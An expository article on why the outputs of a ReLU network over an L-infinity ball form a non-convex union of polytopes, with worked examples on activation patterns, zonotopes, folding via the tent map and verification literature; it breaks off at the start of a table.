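# Why the outputs a ReLU network can reach from an L-infinity ball form a non-convex set that is hard to describe exactly

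## The reachable set and the worst-case problem

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier, for instance, takes the brightness of every pixel and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Very small changes to an input can sometimes change that answer. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove that no change below a stated size will alter a particular network's answer for a particular input. Testing cannot prove this because the possible inputs are effectively infinite in number, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*.

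The reachable set is the set of all outputs that a network produces from the inputs in a given region. For a ReLU network, this set consists of finitely many flat pieces, and their union need not be convex.

### The network and the ball

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, so it sends x to Wx + b. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network alternates the two. It takes d numbers as input, applies an affine map that yields n numbers, applies the ReLU to each of these separately, and goes through this L times in all before one last affine map with no ReLU after it. Each round is a hidden layer, and each of its n coordinates is a neuron. The number that enters a neuron's ReLU is its pre-activation. With L = 2 the whole network is

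f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Papers count layers differently, so L here is the number of hidden layers only. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) defines the depth of such a network as L + 1, while *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) counts L + 2 layers because it includes the input and the output.

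A small network from the lecture notes of Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, makes a useful running example. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons, and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂, so the network computes the larger of its two inputs.

The L-infinity ball B of radius ε > 0 around an input c contains every input in which no coordinate differs from that of c by more than ε. It is a box with equal sides, which is a square when d = 2 and a cube when d = 3. It has 2d faces, because each coordinate has one upper and one lower limit, and 2^d corners, because at a corner every coordinate is at one of its two limits. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has d = 784, which gives 1,568 faces and about 10^236 corners.

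Robustness studies use this ball partly because ε is easy to interpret. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, the ball contains the images in which no pixel has become brighter or darker by more than 0.1. Liu and colleagues give a more technical reason, which is that the L-infinity norm leads to linear constraints. The L1 norm, which limits the total size of all the changes, does too, but a Euclidean ball is round, so no finite list of linear inequalities describes it. Linear functions are also easy to optimise over the box. The function a·x + b reaches its minimum over B when every coordinate with a positive coefficient is ε below its value at the centre c and every coordinate with a negative coefficient is ε above it. The minimum is a·c + b − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and finding it takes d steps even though the box has 2^d corners.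 *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to the linear bounds it computes for every neuron of a network.

The L-infinity ball is still not a good model of how images vary in practice, because moving a picture one pixel to the left can change many coordinates by far more than ε.

### Convex sets and polytopes

A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A box is convex. An L-shaped room is not, since the straight line between the far ends of its two arms passes through the wall. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it; for the L-shaped room, the hull adds a triangle across the inner corner. A polytope is a bounded set that finitely many linear inequalities cut out, such as a triangle, and every polytope is convex. A zonotope is a polytope that is the affine image of a box, such as a parallelogram.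 A triangle does not qualify, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. (Some authors, Liu and colleagues among them, also allow unbounded polytopes. Over a ball everything stays bounded and the difference disappears.)

Affine maps preserve convexity and send polytopes to polytopes. Without ReLUs, a network's affine maps would compose into a single affine map, and the outputs from an L-infinity ball would always form a zonotope. The difficulty of describing the reachable set therefore comes from the ReLUs.

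### Activation patterns and linear regions

A neuron is on when its pre-activation is positive, so the ReLU leaves the value unchanged, and off otherwise, so the ReLU outputs zero. The activation pattern of an input is the list of the states of all Ln neurons. In the running example, the input (2, 1.5) has pre-activations 0.5, 1.5 and −1.5, so its pattern is on, on, off.

Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU amounts to multiplication by one or by zero. For L = 2 the network becomes

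f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃,

where D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. This is an affine function of x. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, and Stargalla and colleagues show by induction over the layers that linear inequalities describe it. The pre-activations of the first layer are affine in x, so requiring a certain state of each neuron costs one linear inequality per neuron. On the inputs that satisfy these inequalities, the outputs of the first layer are affine in x too. That makes the pre-activations of the second layer affine, and the same step applies again, up to layer L. The result is a system of Ln inequalities. Together with the 2d inequalities of the ball they cut out a polytope, once one includes the boundary.

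On a boundary between regions, some neuron's pre-activation equals zero, and whether that neuron counts as on or off is a matter of convention. Stargalla and colleagues count it as off, Sälzer and Lange count it as on, and *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) counts it as both. The choice does not affect the outputs. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, note that f is continuous, so the affine functions of two neighbouring regions agree wherever the regions touch.

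Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions of "linear region" in common use, no two of them equivalent. Some depend on the activation pattern and others only on the function that the network computes. Over the whole plane, the running example has six activation patterns, of which four fill an area and two occupy only half-lines (where x₂ = 0), but the function it computes, the maximum of two numbers, has just two affine pieces. Neighbouring regions with different activation patterns can therefore have the same affine function. The activation pattern is the natural choice for following a set through a network layer by layer, since it records what each ReLU does.

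Over a small ball, many neurons never change state. A neuron is stable if it stays on or stays off for every input in B, and unstable otherwise. In the running example, the ball of radius 1 around (2, 1.5) lets x₁ run from 1 to 3 and x₂ from 0.5 to 2.5. The first neuron's pre-activation, x₁ − x₂, ranges over 0.5 ± 2 by the formula for linear functions, or from −1.5 to 2.5, so this neuron is unstable. The second neuron's pre-activation lies between 0.5 and 2.5, so it is always on, and the third neuron is always off. Only the first neuron can change state, which leaves two patterns. The line x₁ = x₂ cuts the square into two polygons, with f(x) = x₁ on one and f(x) = x₂ on the other.

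Beyond the first hidden layer, these ranges are harder to obtain because the values entering the second layer generally do not fill a box. Verification programs compute lower and upper bounds instead. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats a neuron as active if its lower bound is above zero, inactive if its upper bound is at most zero, and unstable otherwise. A neuron can be classed as unstable merely because its bounds are loose, so a program may well have to handle more unstable neurons than there really are, but never fewer.

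### What is true of every reachable set

The reachable set of the network over the ball B is f(B), the set of all outputs f(x) with x in B. The reachable set at a hidden layer is the set of values that layer takes as x ranges over B. Three facts hold for any weights, centre and radius.

The set f(B) is compact, which here means closed and bounded, because B is compact and continuous functions such as f send compact sets to compact sets. A worst output therefore exists, meaning that some input in B attains the lowest value of a given score rather than only approaching it.

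The set f(B) is also connected. For any two outputs f(x) and f(x′), the straight segment from x to x′ stays inside B because B is convex. Since f is continuous, it maps this segment to an unbroken path in f(B) from f(x) to f(x′). The path may bend, so this argument does not show that f(B) is convex.

Finally, f(B) is a union of finitely many polytopes. There are at most 2^(Ln) activation patterns. For each pattern that occurs in the ball, the inputs with that pattern form a polytope, and f is affine there, so the outputs also form a polytope. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) obtains the result one layer at a time by showing that if the inputs to a layer form a union of polytopes, so do its outputs. In the running example, the region where f(x) = x₁ yields the outputs from 1 to 3, and the region where f(x) = x₂ yields the outputs from 1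 to 2.5. The reachable set is their union, the interval from 1 to 3. The pieces overlap because different regions can produce the same output.

If a network has a single output, its final reachable set is a compact, connected set of real numbers, which is a closed interval and therefore convex. The final reachable set can be non-convex only if the network has at least two outputs.

### Describing the set and finding its worst point

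Two problems concern f(B). One is to describe the set with a finite object, usually a list of polytopes, that can be used to check whether the network can produce a given output. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) names two methods that do this exactly. ExactReach stores a union of polytopes, and NNV stores star sets, which encode polytopes in a form that can be passed through the layers efficiently.

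The other problem is to find only the worst case. Suppose the network is a classifier and the correct class at c is known. The margin against a rival class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival, and a negative margin means misclassification. The worst margin is the minimum of the margin over B. The margin is a linear function of the output vector, with coefficient 1 for the correct class, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere, so finding the worst margin means finding how far f(B) extends in one direction. With m classes, this takes m − 1 minimisations, one for each rival. The network is robust on the ball if all the minima are positive.

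The running example becomes a classifier if its output is the score of the correct class and a rival class has the constant score 1.2. At the centre (2, 1.5) the margin is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. The lowest correct-class score in the ball is 1, reached for instance at the corner (1, 0.5), so the worst margin is −0.2 and the ball contains misclassified inputs. Many researchers instead treat the radius as the unknown and look for the smallest change to c that causes a misclassification.

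In the literature, "reachability" refers to both problems. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) uses "reachability analysis" to mean computing the whole image f(B). Sälzer and Lange use REACH to mean deciding whether, given linear constraints on the inputs and outputs, some allowed input has an allowed output. When the input constraint is the ball and the output constraint is "margin at most zero", REACH is the yes-or-no form of the worst-case problem.

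Given a full description of f(B), one can solve the worst-case problem by using a linear program to minimise the margin over each polytope in the list and keeping the smallest value. To recover the input that produces this value, one must also record which part of the ball each polytope came from.

Solving the worst-case problem does not, in general, determine the reachable set f(B). The minimum in one direction gives a half-space that contains f(B) and touches it. The minima in all directions together determine only the convex hull of f(B), so dents and holes in the set don't affect them. The two problems coincide only when the network has a single output, because f(B) is then an interval with the minimum and maximum as its endpoints.

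NP-hardness is the standard measure of how much computation the second problem needs. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows at most like a power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated quickly into it. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm solves all instances of an NP-hard problem quickly, although particular networks and balls may still be easy.

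## How one ReLU layer turns a box into a non-convex set

A hidden layer first applies an affine map, which sends each input x in the ball to a vector v = Wx + b of n pre-activations. The ReLU then sets the negative entries of v to zero, which gives the layer's output u. Affine maps preserve convexity, so only the ReLU can make the set of outputs non-convex, and whether it does depends on the shape of the set of pre-activations.

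A layer with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, take the box [−1, 1]², which is the L-infinity ball of radius 1 around the origin, and the pre-activations

v₁ = −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5

v₂ = −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5.

### The affine map produces a zonotope

Every point of the ball around c has the form c + ε(t₁, …, t_d), where each tᵢ lies between −1 and 1. The affine map turns this into

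v = (Wc + b) + t₁εw₁ + … + t_dεw_d,

where wᵢ is the i-th column of W. The centre of the ball goes to Wc + b, and each input coordinate adds a line segment that runs from −εwᵢ to εwᵢ. Picking one point on every segment and adding them all to the new centre gives one point of the image, and all possible picks together give the whole image. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) defines zonotopes as sums of segments in just this way, and up to a shift the definition agrees with "affine image of a box".

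The vectors εwᵢ are the generators of the zonotope. Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, represent a zonotope by its centre and its generators, so a program can compute the affine step by transforming d + 1 vectors instead of 2^d corners. The program can also compute the range of each pre-activation, which is the centre's entry in that coordinate plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the generators' entries.

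In the two-neuron example the new centre is (−0.5, −0.5), and the generators are (−1, −1) and (−1.5, 1.5). They are perpendicular, so the zonotope is a tilted rectangle. Adding and subtracting the two pre-activations gives a neat description of it:

v₁ + v₂ = −2x₁ − 1 and v₁ − v₂ = −3x₂.

Since x₁ and x₂ each run from −1 to 1, the rectangle contains exactly the points with −3 ≤ v₁ + v₂ ≤ 1 and −3 ≤ v₁ − v₂ ≤ 3. Its corners are (2, −1), (−1, 2), (−3, 0) and (0, −3). Each pre-activation ranges from −3 to 2, so both neurons are unstable.

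### The ReLU flattens every orthant but one

An orthant is the set of vectors with a given sign in each coordinate. The plane has four orthants (its quadrants), and n-dimensional space has 2^n. Within one orthant the state of every neuron is fixed, so the ReLU multiplies v by a diagonal matrix P of ones and zeros. It therefore maps the part of the zonotope in that orthant to a polytope.

The matrix P depends on the orthant. In the positive orthant, where no coordinate is negative, P is the identity and the ReLU changes nothing. In any other orthant, P sets at least one coordinate to zero, which flattens that part of the zonotope onto a face of the positive orthant. In three dimensions, the positive orthant stays where it is, three orthants map to the three quarter-planes that bound it, three map to its three half-axes, and the all-negative orthant maps to the origin. A layer of n neurons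 can therefore produce up to 2^n pieces, although many of them may be empty or lie inside others.

Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, prove the corresponding statement for the input space of a layer with n inputs, n neurons and an invertible matrix W. The neurons' zero lines (hyperplanes in higher dimensions) cut this space into sectors, and the layer maps each sector where k neurons are on onto a k-dimensional face. Of the 2^n sectors that have volume, only the one with all neurons on still has volume afterwards, so for n = 10 the layer flattens 1,023 of the 1,024 sectors.

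The four quadrants of the two-neuron example give the following pieces. The shares are fractions of the area of the input box.

| Neurons that are on | Share of the box | Image after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1/24 | the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| only the first | 7/24 | the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
| only the second | 7/24 | the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) |
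| neither | 9/24 | the origin |

The triangle is the part of the rectangle in the positive quadrant, where v₁ + v₂ ≤ 1 is the only one of the rectangle's inequalities that further restricts the region. The horizontal segment extends to 2 because the rectangle's corner (2, −1) lies below the axis, and clamping moves it to (2, 0). The half of each segment nearer the origin is an edge of the triangle, so only the outer halves add points to the image. Mao and colleagues write the image as the triangle u₁, u₂ ≥ 0, u₁ + u₂ ≤ 1, together with the pieces of the two axes between 1 and 2.

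About 4% of the box maps to the interior of the triangle, and the rest maps to the axes or the origin.

### The missing midpoint

The input (−1, −1) has pre-activations (2, −1) and output (2, 0). The input (−1, 1) has pre-activations (−1, 2) and output (0, 2). If the image were convex, it would contain the midpoint of these outputs, (1, 1).

No input in the box produces (1, 1), so the image is not convex. A ReLU outputs 1 only when its pre-activation is 1, so the output (1, 1) requires v₁ = v₂ = 1. Since v₁ + v₂ = −2x₁ − 1, x₁ would have to be −1.5, which lies outside the box.

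Along the left side of the box, x₁ stays at −1 while x₂ rises from −1 to 1. The output starts at (2, 0) and moves along the horizontal axis to (1, 0), since the second neuron is off. At x₂ = −1/3 this neuron turns on, and the path bends to follow the slanted edge of the triangle to (0, 1). At x₂ = 1/3 the first neuron turns off, and the path bends again and goes up the vertical axis to (0, 2). The input halfway along, (−1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5), well short of (1, 1), the midpoint of the outputs at the two ends.

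The convex hull of the image is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The hull has area 2 and the image has area 0.5, so the layer cannot produce three quarters of the hull from this ball. A method that replaces the image with its hull passes all of these unreachable vectors on to the next layer.

The symmetry of the example plays no part in this. Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023), in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, push the same box through a layer with less tidy weights:

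v₁ = 0.493x₁ − 1.292x₂ − 0.189

v₂ = 0.926x₁ + 0.675x₂ − 0.148 (rounded to three decimals).

The affine image is a parallelogram with one corner in each quadrant. The ReLU clamps it to a quadrilateral with corners at roughly (0, 0), (1.54, 0), (1.60, 0.10) and (0, 0.94), plus a line segment on the vertical axis from 0.94 to 1.45. No such segment extends past the quadrilateral on the horizontal axis, because the part of the parallelogram below that axis reaches no further right than the quadrilateral's bottom edge.

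To find the exact shape of the output, one needs the points where the rectangle's edges cross the axes as well as its corners. In the example of Mao and colleagues, the ReLU sends one corner to (2, 0), one to (0, 2) and the other two to the origin. These points alone would give the large triangle of their convex hull. The correct shape also depends on the crossings, which are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Zago and colleagues compute such crossings edge by edge before they apply the ReLU.

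### When the image stays convex

If every neuron is stable, the whole zonotope lies in one orthant, so the ReLU applies the same matrix P to all of it and the image is again a zonotope. In the first hidden layer, every neuron is stable for a small enough ball, provided that no pre-activation is zero at the centre c. A neuron keeps its state as long as ε times the sum of its absolute weights is smaller than the absolute value of its pre-activation at c. In the two-neuron example, both pre-activations are −0.5 at c and both weight sums are 2.5, so both neurons are stable for ε below 0.2 and the image is the origin.

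When the radius ε is between 0.2 and 0.5, some inputs turn on the first neuron and some turn on the second, but none turn on both, because v₁ + v₂ is at most 2ε − 1. The image is two segments that meet at a right angle at the origin, so it is already non-convex. Once ε exceeds 0.5, a triangle appears with legs of length 2ε − 1. The segments on the axes have length 2.5ε − 0.5, which is always longer than the legs, so enlarging the ball never makes this image convex again.

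A layer with a single neuron also keeps convexity, even if the neuron is unstable, because its image is an interval. The reachable set of any network with a single output is an interval too, even when the image of a hidden layer is non-convex. For example, if the two-neuron layer is followed by the affine map u₁ + u₂, the reachable set is the interval from 0 to 2.

Unstable neurons alone do not make the image non-convex either. Suppose the affine map is the identity, so the ReLU acts directly on [−1, 1]². Both neurons are unstable and all four activation patterns occur, yet the image is the square [0, 1]². The flattened pieces are two edges and a corner of this square, so they add no points to the part in the positive quadrant. More generally, the ReLU maps any box to a box, because each coordinate varies over its own interval independently of the others, and the ReLU maps each interval to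 an interval or to the single point zero.

A layer can therefore turn a box into a non-convex set only if at least one input coordinate affects two or more neurons. Otherwise, the zonotope before clamping is a box. In the example of Mao and colleagues, x₁ and x₂ each affect both neurons. This tilts the rectangle, so v₁ can reach 2 only when v₂ is negative.

With mixing, a single unstable neuron can be enough to make the output set non-convex. Mao and colleagues use a layer with one input x between −1 and 1 and the pre-activations x + 1 and x. The first never drops below zero, so only the second neuron changes state. The pre-activations form a straight segment from (0, −1) to (2, 1), which the ReLU bends into a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and on to (2, 1). Kopetzki and Günnemann give an example where the set is a region rather than a line. Their zonotope is a hexagon with centre (6, 1) and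 generators (3, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 0.5). Its first coordinate stays between 1 and 11, so the ReLU changes only the second, which runs from −2.5 to 4.5. The part of the hexagon above the horizontal axis meets the axis between 2 and about 8.7, but the part below extends left to 1. The ReLU flattens the lower part onto the axis, leaving a line segment from (1, 0) to (2, 0) that sticks out from the rest of the set.

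Mixing and instability together still do not guarantee a non-convex image. Mao and colleagues also study the pre-activations x₁ − x₂ and x₂ on the box [0, 1]², from which a network can compute the larger of two numbers. The input x₂ enters both neurons and the first neuron is unstable, but the image is a convex triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The max network of the previous section also has one unstable neuron over its ball around (2, 1.5), and its image at the hidden layer is a flat, convex pentagon.

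Neurons that are off throughout the ball contribute only zeros and can be left out. The image of the remaining neurons is convex if and only if clamping produces no vector outside the zonotope of their pre-activations.

To prove the "if" part, we use the fact that the ReLU does not change vectors without negative entries, so the image always contains the part of the zonotope in the positive orthant. If the image also lies inside the zonotope, it equals that part, which is convex because it is the intersection of two convex sets, the zonotope and the orthant.

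For the "only if" part, suppose the image is convex. Each remaining neuron is on for some input, and the corresponding output has a positive entry for that neuron. The average q of these outputs, one for each neuron, has only positive entries and belongs to the image by convexity. Take any output p. Every point on the segment from p to q, except perhaps p itself, has only positive entries and belongs to the image. A ReLU output with only positive entries equals its pre-activation vector, so all these points lie in the zonotope. They come arbitrarily close to p, and the zonotope is closed, so it also contains p.

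In the two-neuron example, the condition fails at (2, 0), whose coordinates add up to 2, because the coordinates of any point in the rectangle add up to at most 1. The square [0, 1]² meets the condition because it is contained in [−1, 1]².

When W is square and invertible, this condition can be pictured in the input space using the work of Vallin and colleagues. They describe a ReLU layer as a projection onto the cone of inputs with no negative pre-activations, followed by an affine map. In the two-neuron example, the cone has its tip at (−0.5, 0) and opens to the left. The projection moves each input to the point that has the same pre-activations, but with negative values set to zero. If each neuron is on somewhere in the ball, the image is convex exactly when every input in the ball stays in the ball under this projection. The input (0, −1) moves to (−1, −1/3), which is still in the ball.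 But the corner (−1, −1) moves to (−1.5, −2/3), which is outside, and its output is the tip (2, 0) of the horizontal spike.

### The union-of-polyhedra theorem

The orthant-by-orthant account also applies to sets other than boxes. A polyhedron is like a polytope but may be unbounded. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) prove in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* that if a set X is a finite union of polyhedra, then ReLU(X) is also a finite union of polyhedra.

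Their proof sorts the vectors of X into three cases. Vectors with only positive entries stay as they are. Vectors with no positive entry all go to the zero vector. The remaining 2^n − 2 sign patterns are mixed, and each gets its own piece. For a polyhedron X and a pattern with matrix P, the piece is

{Pv : v in X, Pv ≥ 0, (I − P)v ≤ 0},

where I is the identity matrix and the inequalities hold entry by entry. The conditions on v are linear inequalities and P is a linear map, so each piece is again a polyhedron. If X consists of N polyhedra, its image consists of at most N · 2^n.

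In the paper's printed formula for the mixed pieces, y = v should be y = Pv, as in the piece above. The derivation a few lines earlier includes P. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* contains the same error. As printed, the formula would include (2, −1) among the outputs of the two-neuron layer, which is impossible because ReLU outputs are never negative. The proof works once P is restored.

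The bound of 2^n is often far from tight. Xiang and colleagues computed the image of the ball of radius 1 around the origin for a random network with three inputs and seven neurons in each hidden layer. The first layer produced 20 polyhedra, compared with the bound of 2^7 = 128.

The theorem allows the starting set to be a union because the second layer receives a union from the first. Algorithms for exact reachability apply the theorem layer by layer. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states a version for the whole network. It treats the input and all intermediate values as coordinates of one vector, and each activation pattern defines one polyhedron in the space of these vectors. Projecting the union of these polyhedra onto the input and output coordinates gives the graph of the network, the set of all pairs (x, f(x)).

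The graph shows which inputs produce each output, while the set of outputs does not. In the two-neuron layer, the outputs (1, 0) and (2, 0) lie on the same axis, but every input on the segment from (−1, −1/3) to (0, −1) produces (1, 0), whereas only the corner (−1, −1) produces (2, 0).

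## What further layers add: folding, holes and overlapping pieces

The second hidden layer cuts and flattens each polytope in the union that the first one produced, just as the first layer did with the image of the ball. The third layer does the same to the results. Bailey and Telgarsky (2018), in *Size-Noise Tradeoffs in Generative Networks*, follow the pieces through a network in this way and note that none of them has a higher dimension than the input.

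### Bent hyperplanes

A first-layer neuron switches between on and off at a hyperplane in the input space, where w·x + b = 0. A second-layer neuron also switches at a hyperplane, but in the space of first-layer outputs. The inputs that the first layer maps onto that hyperplane form a bent hyperplane.

Suppose the first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)), and a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation

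ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1.

When both inputs are positive, this equals x₁ + x₂ − 1, so the neuron switches between off and on along the slanted segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). When only x₁ is positive, it switches along the vertical line x₁ = 1, which runs down from (1, 0). When only x₂ is positive, it switches along the horizontal line x₂ = 1, which runs left from (0, 1). When neither is positive, the pre-activation is −1 and the neuron stays off. The boundary is therefore a single line that bends at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

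Both bends lie on the axes, where the first-layer neurons switch. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that, except for a set of weights of measure zero, a bent hyperplane can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron, because it coincides with one flat hyperplane inside each activation region of the earlier layers.

The axes divide the ball of radius 2 around the origin into four regions, and the bent line splits three of them, which makes seven. The set of inputs that turn the second-layer neuron on is not convex, because it contains (1.5, −2) and (−2, 1.5) but not their midpoint. The axes cut this set into three convex regions, each with its own activation pattern.

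Merging convex activation regions that share an affine function can produce a non-convex region. Stargalla and colleagues give an example network that computes max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)). It equals −x₂ on three activation regions whose union is not convex. The union contains (−1, −0.1) and (1, 0.9) but not their midpoint (0, 0.4), where the network outputs 0 instead of −0.4.

If the constant −1 in the pre-activation above becomes 0, the boundary fills the whole quadrant where neither input is positive instead of forming a line, because the first layer maps that quadrant to the origin. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, give this type of example and prove that almost all weights avoid it, though a network without biases is one of the exceptions.

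Bent hyperplanes can also form closed loops. In an example from Gaines and Bi's *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026), three first-layer neurons divide the plane into seven regions. The bent line of one second-layer neuron forms a ring through six of them, splitting each in two and bringing the total to 13. A straight line could pass through at most four of the seven.

A ring in the plane requires at least three neurons in some earlier layer. This follows from a theorem that several groups proved independently and that Grigsby and Lindsey prove again. If a network has one output and at least two inputs, and no hidden layer has more neurons than there are inputs, then the set of inputs whose output equals a given threshold is either empty or unbounded. A ring is bounded, so a later neuron's pre-activation cannot produce one when every earlier layer has at most two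 neurons.

A bent hyperplane can also fall into separate parts. Since |x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁), a second-layer neuron can have the pre-activation |x₁| − 1, which is zero on the two parallel lines x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1. The pre-activation |x₁| − |x₂| is zero on both diagonals of the plane, so the bent line crosses itself at the origin. Small changes to the weights or biases can remove such crossings. By the transversality theorem of Grigsby and Lindsey, for almost all weights the pre-activation is nonzero at every corner of the earlier layers' regions. In the plane, one segment then arrives and one leaves wherever the bent line meets an earlier boundary, so the line does not cross itself. For example, adding a small constant to |x₁| − |x₂| separates the cross into two V-shaped lines.

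### Folding an interval

One neuron in a deep layer can switch hundreds of times along a short segment of inputs. The standard example uses the tent map

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2)

on the interval [0, 1]. T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, and it falls back to 0 as x goes on to 1. It thus folds the interval in half and stretches the result to the original length. T maps [0, 1] into itself, so its output is a valid input for another copy of T, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies this as the reason why a deep network can naturally repeat the map.

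Let Tᵏ be the tent map composed with itself k times. On the left half of the interval, Tᵏ(x) = Tᵏ⁻¹(2x), which is the whole graph of Tᵏ⁻¹ squeezed into half the width. On the right half, Tᵏ(x) = Tᵏ⁻¹(2 − 2x), which is the mirror image of the left half. This is why Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, calls T the mirror map. Each composition therefore doubles the number of linear pieces, and Tᵏ has 2ᵏ of them. It equals 0 at the even multiples of 2⁻ᵏ and 1 at the odd multiples.

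A network with k layers of three ReLUs can output the pair (x, Tᵏ(x)). In layer i, let t = Tⁱ⁻¹(x). One neuron carries x forward as ReLU(x), and the other two compute ReLU(t) and ReLU(t − 1/2), which the next affine map combines into T(t). The ball of radius 1/2 around the input 1/2 is the interval [0, 1], so the reachable set is the graph of Tᵏ over that interval, a zigzag of 2ᵏ segments. For k = 10, 30 ReLUs produce 1,024 segments.

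Any convex subset of the zigzag lies within a single segment, so describing the zigzag exactly as a union of convex sets requires at least 1,024 sets.

With one hidden layer of n neurons, the output has at most n + 1 pieces over an interval, because each neuron switches at most once. The same zigzag would take at least 1,023 neurons. In general, Tᴸ has 2ᴸ − 1 kinks, so a shallow network needs a width of at least 2ᴸ − 1, while a network with L layers needs a width of only 3 (*Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, 2026).

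The deep network's kinks come from the neuron in each layer that computes ReLU(t − 1/2). In layer i, this neuron switches wherever Tⁱ⁻¹(x) = 1/2, which happens at 2ⁱ⁻¹ inputs. In the tenth layer, this neuron's "bent hyperplane" consists of 512 isolated points. Together, the ten layers produce 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 kinks.

Telgarsky generalizes this observation by comparing sums of functions with compositions. If one function of a single variable has p linear pieces and another has q, their sum has at most p + q, since each of its kinks comes from a kink in one of the two functions. Their composition can have pq pieces, because the values of the inner function on each of its pieces may cover an interval containing all the kinks of the outer function. A ReLU network adds up weighted outputs from the neurons in each layer and composes successive layers.

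He then uses the folds to show that some classification tasks require far more neurons in a shallow network than in a deep one. His example is to label 2ᵏ evenly spaced points whose classes alternate. A network with two neurons in each of 2k layers labels all of them correctly. A network with l layers misclassifies at least a sixth of the points if it has at most 2^((k−3)/l − 1) neurons per layer. For k = 23, this means a two-layer network with up to 512 neurons per layer misclassifies at least a sixth of the points, while the deep network labels them all correctly with 92 neurons in total.

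The folds make the function very steep. The slope of Tᵏ is ±2ᵏ, so with k = 10, a change of less than 0.001 in the input can move the second output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* uses a function-space norm that measures the size of a network's weights. It shows that the norm needed to represent Tᴸ grows exponentially with L at any depth of at least two, so adding depth reduces the norm little or not at all.

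Hanin and Rolnick doubt that typical networks fold this much. To create many activation patterns, a neuron's pre-activation must cross zero many times, which requires large or carefully coordinated gradients. They argue that neither is likely at a proper random initialisation and that both seem hard to learn by gradient descent. The zigzag shows how complicated a reachable set can be, but it is poor evidence of how complicated the set is for an ordinary trained network.

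### Folding in more dimensions

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) describes the layers of a network as folding operations. In the paper's terms, a map identifies two sets of inputs if it sends both to the same set of outputs. The map (x₁, x₂) → (|x₁|, |x₂|) folds the plane once along each axis and so identifies all four quadrants. A ReLU network can compute this map with four neurons followed by an affine map.

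Whatever the later layers compute on the folded quadrant appears in all four quadrants of the input. If a later neuron changes between inactive and active where its two inputs add up to 1, its boundary in the input space is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| = 1, made up of one segment and its three mirror images. The next layers can fold the quadrant again, which multiplies the number of copies. The weights and biases determine where each fold lies and how far the layer stretches the result, so the folds need not follow the axes or preserve lengths.

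Montúfar and colleagues point out that each linear region of a network, as they define it, has positive volume, so a small enough change to the weights of a network with many folds does not reduce its number of regions. Weights drawn from a continuous distribution over the surrounding parameter space therefore have a positive probability of producing at least as many regions. This probability may be tiny, so the result is compatible with the doubts of Hanin and Rolnick.

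Direct evidence of folding in trained networks is weaker. Montúfar and colleagues took pairs of training examples that gave a hidden neuron similar values, and changed one example in each pair until the values matched exactly. They treated the resulting inputs as points in two regions that the neuron maps to the same values. But a continuous function of many inputs takes the same value at many points anyway, so a match at one neuron does not show that a whole layer maps two regions onto the same set.

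### A reachable set with a hole

A reachable set can also surround points that the network cannot produce. Consider a network with one input t between 0 and 4, one hidden layer of four neurons, and the outputs

p = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(t − 3)

q = ReLU(t − 1) − ReLU(t − 2) − ReLU(t − 3).

The output (p, q) goes once around the unit square.

| Input t | Output (p, q) | Side of the square |
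|---|---|---|
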